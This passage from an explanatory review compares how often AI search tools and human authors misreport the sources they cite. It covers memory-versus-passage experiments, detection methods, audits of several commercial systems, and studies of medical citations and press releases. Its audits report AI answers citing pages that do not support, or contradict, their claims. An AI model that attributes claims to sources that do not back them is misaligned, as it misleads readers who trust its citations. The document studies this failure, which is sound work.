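Abbas and colleagues accept the objection. They write that their test is better described as measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence", and that this is the same as reliance on memory only when the false value is plausible. To see how much plausibility matters, they varied how far the false year was from the true one.

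| Difference from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the standard test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Changing a date by two to five years rarely makes it implausible, so the figures of 4.6% and 8.5% are the best estimates from this study. Implausible dates therefore seem to account for roughly 40% of the rates in the standard test. Some of the remaining cases could still reflect good judgement, because an edited passage can contradict itself. If it dates a film to 1979 but mentions a sequel "three years later, in 1980", a careful reader would notice the inconsistency.

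A model may be right to reject the date in a passage, but it should not cite that passage for the date it gives instead. It could omit the citation or point out the disagreement, as the 14B model did in 43 answers even when the false year was only a few years off. Wallat and colleagues also suggest listing "model memory" as a source.

The test could also underestimate how often models rely on memory. It always creates a conflict between the page and the model's memory, and a model might follow the page when they conflict but use its memory when they agree. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that conflict tests confuse where a claim came from with how the model settles a disagreement. It proposes examples in which the model has only one source available, either the text or its memory. That makes the origin of each claim clear, but it excludes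 the case of most interest, in which both sources contain the fact. Either might then have been enough to produce the claim, so there may be no single correct answer about which one the model used.

### Ten ways to detect memory without editing the source

Substitution is a laboratory test, but a search tool would need to detect memory claims in ordinary answers. Abbas and colleagues therefore tried ten detection methods on the claims they had already labelled. They scored each method by its AUROC, which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen memory claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

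An NLI model, the standard way to check a citation, did no better than guessing. Its scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models, even though Abbas and colleagues used whichever retrieved passage best supported the claim. Three other NLI models did no better, and checking only the cited passage did not help either.

Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the source does support the claim. This argument is sound for ordinary answers, as the "Berlin" example showed.

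But that argument does not explain the experimental result, because the NLI model was given the edited passages, which no longer agreed with the memory claims. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory claims had its number in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet the NLI model scored the memory claims as slightly better supported on average (0.33 against 0.21). The experiment therefore shows mainly that these NLI models are bad at detecting a wrong date. The more basic problem is that a passage's support for a claim does not show where the claim came from. This follows from logic and would remain true with a perfect NLI model.

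The other methods use the model's probabilities. The table groups all ten methods by what they measure and gives their average scores across the six models.

| What the method measures | Methods | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's predictions at the disputed number | Change in entropy; Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.79 for both |
| How the passages change the likelihood of the whole sentence or answer | Sentence likelihood; ConSens | 0.67 and 0.70 |
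| How much individual passages contribute | Two leave-one-out methods; necessity; sufficiency | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether the passages support the claim, or which source the model favours | NLI; TrustMargin | 0.51 and 0.46 |

The idea behind the best methods is that passages should tell a model little if it already knows the answer. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next word or number. If the possible continuations have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

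*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Suppose a model without any passages gives 1977 a probability of 90% and one other year 10%. Its entropy is 0.47 bits. With the passages, the probability of 1977 rises to 99% and the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, a drop of only 0.39 bits. For an obscure film, the model might start with eight equally likely years, which is 3 bits, and end at the same 0.08 bits. This larger drop of 2.92 bits suggests that the passages supplied the date.

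The test has to measure the model's confidence in a detail without the passages as well as with them. When Abbas and colleagues measured it only with the passages present, the scores identified claims from memory no better than guessing for five of the six models, and the sixth model had only six such claims. A model that has just read a date in a passage is confident of it whether or not it could have supplied the date from memory.

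Leave-one-out methods remove a passage and measure how much less likely the claim becomes. They do worse partly because several passages often contain the same fact, so removing one has little effect even if the model took the fact from it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also found that existing attribution methods fail when the text overlaps with the model's own knowledge.

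Even the score of 0.79 is optimistic, because the detector was given the number to examine. When it had to examine every number in an answer, its score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

More basically, these methods detect whether the model knows a detail, which doesn't establish that it used that knowledge in its answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the disputed numbers without any passages. When the passages gave a false number, it kept its own in only 29 of these cases (13.2%) and followed the passages in the other 191. Knowing a number did make a claim from memory more likely, since the rate was only 2.9% for numbers the model could not produce. But among the numbers it knew, the detector's score was only 0.65.

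Yu, Xing and colleagues could often tell from the internal activity of nine small open models whether a passage was likely to have been in the training data, with scores of 0.71 to 0.95. They note that this does not show which source the model used for a particular answer. A model that saw a page in training can still read it again when answering.

### Why most alarms would be false

Because memory claims are uncommon, false alarms are a serious problem even for a detector with a score of 0.79. Suppose an AI search tool produces 1,000 cited claims, of which 80 come from memory, about the rate for Qwen2.5-7B in the standard test. The figures below are illustrative, but a detector with a score of about 0.79 could produce them.

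| Setting | Memory claims flagged | Other claims flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 56 of 80 (70%) | 230 of 920 (25%) | 56 of 286 (20%) |
| Cautious | 24 of 80 (30%) | 46 of 920 (5%) | 24 of 70 (34%) |

On the sensitive setting, four out of five warnings would be false. The cautious setting would lower that to two out of three, but it would miss most of the claims that came from memory. If only 46 claims in 1,000 came from memory, as in the test with nearby dates, the cautious setting would flag about 14 of them and 48 other claims, so only 22% of its warnings would be correct.

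In their own data, Abbas and colleagues found that the share of correct flags was highest for Qwen2.5-14B, at 45%. That model had more claims drawn from memory to find than most of the other models.

Whether this is good enough depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed memory claim cost *c*. If a share *p* of the flags is correct, each flag saves *pc* on average and costs 1 − *p*, so flagging is worthwhile only when

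*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a false alarm is as bad as a missed memory claim, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half the flags are correct, and none of the six models reached this level. If a missed memory claim is three times as bad, 25% is enough, and the cautious setting in the table above would be worth using. There is a good case for this weighting, because a false alarm only sends the reader to check a sound citation. But with this weighting, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% for the 14B model and by no more than 7.4% for any other.

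### Larger and commercial models

Abbas and colleagues tested only small, open models, which are far less capable than today's leading systems. They suggest that larger models may rely on memory more, since the rate rose with size in the Qwen family, but they did not test this.

Results in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggest that the trend may not continue. Jeripity Venkata put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Even for the best-known subjects, these models almost always followed the text. They did so less often when they had already answered the question from memory, rightly or wrongly, earlier in the conversation. Claude and GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer about 85% of the time.

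These figures are not directly comparable with the rates for Qwen and Llama. A single false sentence contains no other clues to the truth, whereas an edited passage may contain several. The models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence, so they often had no correct memory to use. Jeripity Venkata also did not ask for citations.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 real facts that had changed after their training ended, such as a footballer's club or the head of a company. A model that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer. Because the facts really had changed, that answer can't be defended as a sensible refusal to believe a false source. When GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, used its own web search, 2.6% of its answers contradicted a page they cited. When every model received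 the same search results, the figure was 1.0% for Luna and between 1.8% and 9.4% for six set-ups of open models.

Outdated answers were rare, but the pages they cited usually contradicted them. On questions that asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the answer for 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers, compared with 6 of 694 attached to current ones. This would be expected if the model's memory sometimes overrides the source, but an outdated answer can also come from an outdated page. In August 2026, Luna wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him, and cited an old article on PayPal's website. Luna could have taken Chriss's name from that article or from the search results.

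Testing with facts that have changed also misses the cases in which memory and source agree. Counterfactual substitution could provide some evidence about these cases. It requires only control over the passages, so researchers could run it on a leading commercial model. The best detection methods are harder to apply because they need the model's probabilities with and without the passages, which the companies do not provide. Neither Jeripity Venkata nor Walters and colleagues combined substitution with citations, so their results do not measure how often the leading models cite pages for facts already in their memory.

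## How often do AI search tools misreport the pages they cite?

Published failure rates for AI search range from about one in ten claims to nearly all of them. Two audits of the same Google product in 2026 found rates of 11% and 43%. In general, auditors mainly check whether the cited pages support an answer's claims, not whether the model relied on those pages. Their results differ partly because they test different tools and questions, and partly because they count different things.

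The largest of these audits is *Verified Misguidance*, which produced the CiteTrace dataset. Its researchers took the titles of 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange sites, on subjects from medicine and law to cooking and bicycles. They chose sites where good answers require expertise and companies have an interest in what people are told. Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, they put every question to ten models with web search through the model providers' APIs. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations, and the researchers could judge 761,495 of them.

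An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, graded each citation on the five-level scale described earlier.

| Level | Share of citations | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated | 24.5% | Yes |

The headline failure rate, 30.6%, is the sum of the last two rows. Most failures are complete. In one, Perplexity's Sonar wrote that swimmers should take daily spore probiotics to strengthen their defences, and cited a page on a probiotics company's blog that discusses chlorine and bromine but doesn't mention spore probiotics.

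### Differences between companies and models

| Company | Failure rate of each model | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.3%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 13.1% | 12.9% |
| Perplexity | Sonar Reasoning Pro: 18.0%; Sonar: 34.1% | 28.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 30.0%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 33.1% | 31.9% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning: 40.5%; reasoning: 42.6% | 41.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 42.3%; GPT-5 mini: 44.9% | 43.8% |

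Two models from the same company usually had similar rates, and the larger one was not reliably better. The researchers attribute 88% of the variance in average fidelity among the ten models to the provider, and they suspect that the companies' search systems are responsible. Individual citations vary much more than these averages, and the published figures imply that the provider explains only about 7% of that variation. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a company's search system from the effects of its training methods or its way of attaching citations.

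Perplexity's reasoning model had about half the failure rate of its ordinary model and gave half as many citations. It may have cited only when it had good support, or the two models may differ in other ways. In the other comparison, xAI's reasoning model did slightly worse than its ordinary one.

An AI search tool can report its sources faithfully and still cite poor ones. By the researchers' criteria, about 31% of Claude's citations were to a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question, compared with 8% of GPT-5's. The pattern roughly holds among the other companies' models. The most faithful of these, Sonar Reasoning Pro, had one of the highest rates of unsuitable sources.

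### Which way do the flaws push the figure?

The 30.6% figure depends on choices about what to judge and how. Some of these choices make it too low as an estimate of how often answers misreport their sources, and others make it too high.

| Feature of the audit | Effect on the failure rate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified and contradicted claims pass | Too low | Counting them would raise the rate to 38.8% |
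| The judge treats incidental details as secondary | Too low | A detail from memory can pass if the main claim is sound |
| The judge checks each citation separately | Too high | If three citations follow a claim and only one supports it, two fail |
| For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the judge reads the two sentences before the citation | Too high | The citation may belong only to the second sentence |
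| The crawler keeps only the first 50,000 characters of a page | Too high | A claim from later in a long report looks fabricated |
| The crawler could read only 58.3% of the cited addresses | Unknown | Nobody knows how faithfully the answers reported the other pages |

The first two rows matter most for overstatement and injected details, because the headline rate includes almost none of either.

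The judge could also be too strict about inference. In a case that the paper presents as a fabrication, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a death rate of 0.63%, so about 99.4% survived. The researchers searched the page for "99.4%", didn't find it, and correctly described the figure as the model's own calculation. But the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues allows simple arithmetic like this. The paper doesn't show how many of the citations it counts as fabricated are like this one.

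The largest source of uncertainty is the unread pages, which account for 36.8% of all citations. The true failure rate could be anywhere from about 19%, if every citation to an unread page was sound, to about 57%, if every one failed.

The researchers call their rates "conservative lower bounds", partly because the crawler failed most often on forums and question-and-answer sites, which tend to be less suitable sources. This gives reason to expect more unsuitable sources among the unread pages, but not more misreporting, since a model can report a forum post accurately. Dead links are a better reason to treat the rates as lower bounds, because a reader can't use them to verify anything. The crawler could never reach between 2% and 5% of the addresses cited by most models, and about 15% of those cited by Google's two models.

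### Did the judge read Claude's words or the page's?

Claude's low failure rate may be partly or wholly an artefact of how the researchers extracted the passage of the answer that goes with each citation. The companies return citations in different formats, and for Claude, the researchers' paper lists a field called "cited_text" as that passage. According to *Web search tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, this field contains up to 150 characters from the cited source rather than from the answer. In the documentation's example, Claude's answer gives the date and place of Claude Shannon's birth, while the field contains the opening words of Shannon's Wikipedia article.

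If the researchers gave the judge that field, the judge was comparing each page with an extract from the same page. One example in the paper fits this explanation. The sentence attributed to Claude Haiku, about exercising after giving blood, matches the cited fitness blog word for word, including the aside "a recipe for injury". This isn't proof, because Claude could have copied the sentence, which is also slightly longer than 150 characters. Checking the dataset against Claude's original answers would settle this.

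An extract from a page should nearly always count as supported, so a failure rate of 13% would mean the method rejects a page's own words that often, perhaps because the page had changed or the crawler had missed part of it. Some of the other companies' failures would then also be false alarms. Much of the difference between providers would disappear too, since Anthropic is the main outlier. The failure rate for the eight models other than Claude is 35.6%.

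### From one citation to a whole answer

Even a low failure rate per citation can affect most answers, because each answer has many citations. If a share *p* of citations fail, an answer has *n* citations and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *p* is 13.1% and the average answer has 12.7 citations the judge could grade. The formula gives 1 − 0.869¹²·⁷, or about 83%, but the observed share was 62.9%. The same gap appears for all ten models, including these five, so it doesn't depend on whether the figures for Claude are right.

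| Model | Failures per citation | Citations per answer | Answers affected, if independent | Answers affected, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 12.7 | 83% | 62.9% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 6.8 | 74% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 7.2 | 92% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 5.8 | 96% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 9.0 | 99% | 91.8% |

Failed citations are concentrated in fewer answers than they would be if errors were independent. Claude Sonnet's answers with at least one failed citation contain 2.6 on average, rather than the expected 2.0. One reason is that several citations often follow the same sentence, so if the model invented the claim, they all fail.

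Another reason is that some answers have many more citations than others. If half of Claude's answers had 3 citations and half had 22, the average would be close to the real one, but independent errors would affect only 65% of answers. The published averages don't show how much of the gap comes from this. Either way, some answers have no errors and others have several, so a reader can't assume that errors are spread evenly.

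For the worst model, 96% of answers contained at least one "structurally misleading" citation, though the paper's abstract describes this as a share of users. That figure includes citations that reported a page accurately but whose source was of an unsuitable type or had the wrong purpose. For misreporting alone, the highest figure is the 91.8% in the table.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

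Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, reach far more people than the developer interfaces CiteTrace tested. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and Google produced an overview for 13.7% of them. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, check each claim against the text of all the pages its overview cited.

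The cited pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. The remaining 11.0% failed:

- 7.0% were missing from every cited page. One overview claimed that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a site that none of its sources mentioned.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, when a source explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
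- 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed, such as the release year of a film.

This rate could easily be too high. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to 5.3%. The study also wrongly counted some weather claims as failures, because the forecasts had changed by the time the crawler fetched the pages.

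But the test was lenient in other ways. A claim passed if *any* page cited in the overview supported it, even if the citation beside the claim pointed elsewhere. Claims rated "vague" didn't count as failures, though some went beyond their sources. One overview gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars ceremony, although the sources gave a time only for the 2025 ceremony and a typical length. Many readers would call that an overstatement, since it presents an estimate as a schedule. If all vague claims had counted as failures, the rate would have been 15.4%.

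Here too, errors were concentrated. With 13.1 claims per overview, independent errors at 11% would affect 78% of overviews. The observed figure was 58%.

In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested the same product on 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations for testing AI models. A specialised checking model, HallOumi, compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it. After correcting for HallOumi's errors, the researchers estimated that the pages did not support 43.3% of the cited statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

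Health was among the *best* categories in the earlier audit, with a failure rate of just 5.2%. Several differences could explain the contrast.

- **Questions:** Xu and colleagues had only 74 overviews on health, all from trending searches. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a particular patient's circumstances, for which a web page is less likely to have a ready answer.
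- **Pages:** Xu and colleagues checked every page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only those attached to the statement.
- **Checker:** HallOumi was strict. On 100 statements that people also labelled, it disagreed with them 19 times, and in 16 of those cases the people had found support that it missed. The correction allows for this, but 100 statements are few, so the 43.3% could be off by several points.
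- **Time:** Google could have changed the system between April and September.

Neither study shows how much each of these matters, but the health audit's treatment of unreadable pages probably made the failure rate too low. If one of a statement's pages was unreadable, the audit still counted the statement as supported when another page backed it up, but left it out of the calculation when none did.

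Agnoli and colleagues also counted factual claims with no citation, which an audit of citations would miss. These made up 20.8% of all statements in the overviews. Of the 3,481 overviews, 327 had no citations at all. The share was 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk, where a poor answer could do more harm, and 6.4% for low-risk questions.

Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews' medical answers with criteria written by doctors and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. Xu and colleagues similarly found little connection between a source's credibility and how faithfully the overviews reported it.

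### News answers and research reports

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. These included missing attributions as well as incorrect or misleading ones, so the category is broader than misreporting a cited page. According to an EBU press release (2025), 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information.

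Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing figure. The full report by the EBU and BBC gives a rate of 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. In CiteTrace, the Gemini models ranked in the middle. CiteTrace tested newer models, but it also used a different measure. Journalists treat an answer without a citation as a sourcing problem, while CiteTrace excludes it because there is no citation to grade.

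The news study suggests some improvement during 2025. For questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study that February to 37% in the later news study, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Research tools produced the widest range of results. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and research systems in August 2025. More than half were leading questions on debated topics, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. An LLM judge compared every statement with every source the system listed. This produced two measures: the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, and citation accuracy, which is the share of citations whose page supports the statement. The table shows six of the nine systems.

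| System | Statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 did much better as a deep research agent than as a search tool, so the same model can have very different failure rates in different products. The deep research version listed more sources and gave more than three times as many citations per statement.

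The figures at the bottom of the table are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements, of which the judge classed about 7 as relevant. If sources supported only 2.5% of those, just one report in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Yet the reports averaged about six citations, and if 58% of them were accurate, that is three or four per report. Most of these would have to belong to statements the judge classed as irrelevant, a category meant for introductions and conclusions without factual content. An error in classifying or matching the statements is more likely. The judge's verdicts on support also had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's, on 100 examples.

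A very high failure rate is not impossible for a research tool, however, as Hirsch and colleagues found with TrajectoryKit.

### The same answer, five different scores

The table below sets the five audits side by side.

| Audit | Answers collected | Unit | What counts as a failure | Who judged | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verified Misguidance* | March–April 2026 | One citation | The page lacks the claim, or the answer ties it to the wrong context | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% |
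| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | One claim | No cited page supports it, a cited page contradicts it, or the pages disagree | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | One cited statement | None of the pages cited for it supports it | HallOumi, with a correction | 43.3% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | One relevant statement | No listed source supports it | GPT-5 | 12.5% to 97.5% in the six systems above |
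| EBU and BBC | 2025 | One answer | A significant sourcing problem | Journalists | 31% |

The effect of the unit is easiest to see with an invented answer that makes four claims and cites five pages, A to E.

| Claim | Pages cited | Which pages support it? |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B and C | Only A |
| Second | D | Only A |
| Third | E | Only E |
| Fourth | None | None |

*Verified Misguidance* would fail the citations to B, C and D, which are three of the five, or 60%. Agnoli and colleagues would fail only the second of the three cited claims, or 33%, and count the fourth claim separately as uncited. Xu and colleagues would pass the second claim because page A supports it and fail only the fourth, or 25%. *DeepTRACE* would also count 25% of the statements as unsupported. A journalist in the news study who considered the missing citation a significant problem would fail the whole answer,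 or 100%.

These rates should not be averaged, and a lower rate does not necessarily mean a better tool. Agnoli and colleagues' measure is the most relevant for a reader who checks only the link beside a claim, while Xu and colleagues' suits a reader willing to open every page. Comparisons between tools are safest within a single audit, if the auditors extracted the same kind of text from each tool.

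The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released new generations of models since spring 2026, and only the health audit is more recent. The 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, in which 51.5% of statements had full support, is now mainly of historical interest.

Even researchers can confuse the share of answers that lack full support with the share of individual statements that are unsupported. *Verified Misguidance* reports that a 2025 medical audit by Kevin Wu and colleagues found that up to 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources. Xu and colleagues cite what appears to be the same result as between 50% and 90% of statements. If each answer contains ten statements and errors are independent, 90% of answers will have at least one unsupported statement when only 21% of statements are unsupported.

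## How often do human authors misreport the works they cite?

Medical authors misreport about one in six of the claims they attribute to other works, according to an estimate in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. In this field, a quotation is any claim that an author credits to a reference, usually in the author's own words, so it is much like a cited claim in an AI answer. In each study, people compared the claims with the cited works.

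| Error | Usual definition | Example | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | The source does not support the claim at all | A paper states that memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cites sources that never mention the syndrome | 8.0% |
| Minor | A factual slip that leaves the main claim standing | "42 patients", when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients | 7.8% |
| Secondary | The cited work took the finding from another work | A paper cites a review article for a disease rate that an earlier study measured | 5.3% |
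| Any of these | | | 16.9% |

The first three rates don't add up to the last because each comes from a different subset of the studies.

These categories don't match the ones used for AI answers. A major error can be a contradiction or an unsupported claim, and overstatement has no category of its own. A dropped "may" could count as a major error, a minor error or no error, depending on the checker. The pooled figures therefore don't show how often medical authors overstate their sources. They also combine studies with very different error rates. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's rate would probably fall, runs from 5% to 46%.

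The errors also affect points that matter to a paper's message. Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier study by Baethge in which 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to that message and another 74% were of intermediate importance.

### Has accuracy improved?

Jergas and Baethge's first review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), estimated an error rate of 25.4% from 28 studies. Most of the drop to 16.9% in their later review comes from a change in how they calculated the rate.

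Authors often cite a reference more than once, so the error rate is lower when errors are counted per quotation than per reference. Suppose a paper has 100 references and cites each 1.56 times, the average in the studies that reported it. If 25 of the resulting 156 quotations are wrong, the paper has 25 errors per 100 references, but 16% of its quotations are wrong. Many older studies reported only the number of references, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations for 22 of the 46 studies. When they applied the same method to the 28 studies in their first review, the error rate from that review fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

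They found no trend in the error rate for quotations published between 1984 and 2022. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, which also counts quotations instead of references, gives a similar estimate of 14.5% for original research articles.

The new method may underestimate the rate. If a study checked only one use of each reference, the estimated total number of quotations includes some that nobody checked. The pooled rate was 12.7% for studies with an estimated total and 21.5% for the rest.

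Psychology looks similar. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Cobb and colleagues of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals. About 19% of the claims either left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the earlier research entirely.

Chen and colleagues also describe the notorious case of a 1980 letter on opioid use among hospital patients, which later authors cited as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general. By 2017, more than 600 publications had cited the letter, and fewer than a fifth of them mentioned the hospital setting. The resulting belief that addiction was rare contributed to the opioid epidemic.

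### From paper to press release to news

A press release is a closer human counterpart to an AI summary, since it retells one paper for people who mostly won't read it. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with its paper and with any resulting news stories, 668 in all, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

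- **Advice:** the release or story gives more direct advice than the paper does.
- **Causal claims:** the paper reports a correlation, and the release or story makes a stronger causal statement. The coders used a seven-point scale on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks above "is associated with" and below "increases".
- **Claims about humans:** the research used animals, cells or simulations, and the release or story applies it to people when the paper does not.

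Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015 (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019). The table gives both sets of results. Each rate covers only the cases where its test applies, so the causal figures cover only correlational research.

| Exaggeration | Year of release | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
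|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Claims about humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Claims about humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

Judging from the 2011 figures, about 70% of the news stories that exaggerated a causal claim followed a university press release that had already done so. Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible, since scientists usually help draft the releases and approve them.

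In the second study, the link between press releases and news held up for causal claims and claims about humans, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because of how they defined exaggerated advice. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, their definition counts the warning as an exaggeration. Peters and Chin-Yee's test of AI summaries has a similar weakness, since it counts harmless changes of tense as overstatements.

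Claims about humans became less common in press releases, perhaps because most of the universities had signed an agreement to be open about animal research. Neither study found that exaggerated press releases got significantly more coverage. However, Bratton and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

These studies can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a journalist who read only the paper might have drawn the same unwarranted conclusion as the press officer. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with nine UK press offices and 312 releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). They suggested changes to a random selection of the releases before publication. Some suggestions matched the strength of the causal wording to the evidence, and others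 added an explicit statement about whether the study could establish a cause.

The randomised comparison found only a small effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had tried to correct the press release's wording and in 52% when they had not. The difference for the stories' main claims was not significant. The comparison was limited because many releases in the comparison group were already cautious and press offices turned down some of the suggested changes.

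When Adams and colleagues instead grouped the releases by their final wording, the differences were much larger. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the release's headline did, and 32% of the time if it didn't. One in five news stories included a statement about causality if the release had one, compared with fewer than one in a hundred otherwise. But this comparison wasn't randomised, and careful press offices may differ from others in more than their wording. Neither analysis found that cautious claims reduced coverage.

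*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the rate of causal overstatement in press releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. Some press offices may have changed their habits after the 2014 study, but the fall could have other causes, including chance. The corresponding fall in news stories was not significant.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

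Errors in citations can also build on one another. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres contain abnormal amounts of β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

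Ten of the papers contained the experimental data that mattered most. Four of them, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, while the other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to the ten papers.

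Greenberg gave names to several ways in which citation strengthened the claim. Checking each citation against its source would catch only some of them.

| Distortion | What happened | Would checking each citation catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Authors cited the supportive data and ignored the rest | No, because each citation can be accurate |
| Amplification | Authors cited reviews and other papers that had no data on the claim | No, if the review makes the claim |
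| Citation diversion | Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, though it found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the others | Yes |
| Citation transmutation | One paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes"; a later one cited it for the statement that they come before other damage | Yes |
| Dead-end citation | Authors cited papers that did not address the point at all | Yes |

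In transmutation, a later paper overstates a claim by dropping a hedge from the paper it cites. Of the 37 citations for the claim that β amyloid appears early in the disease, 9 were dead ends, meaning that the cited paper didn't address the claim.

Amplification had the greatest reach. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three citation paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. A single review article was on 63% of those paths. A reader following the references would have met the claim repeatedly without finding new evidence.

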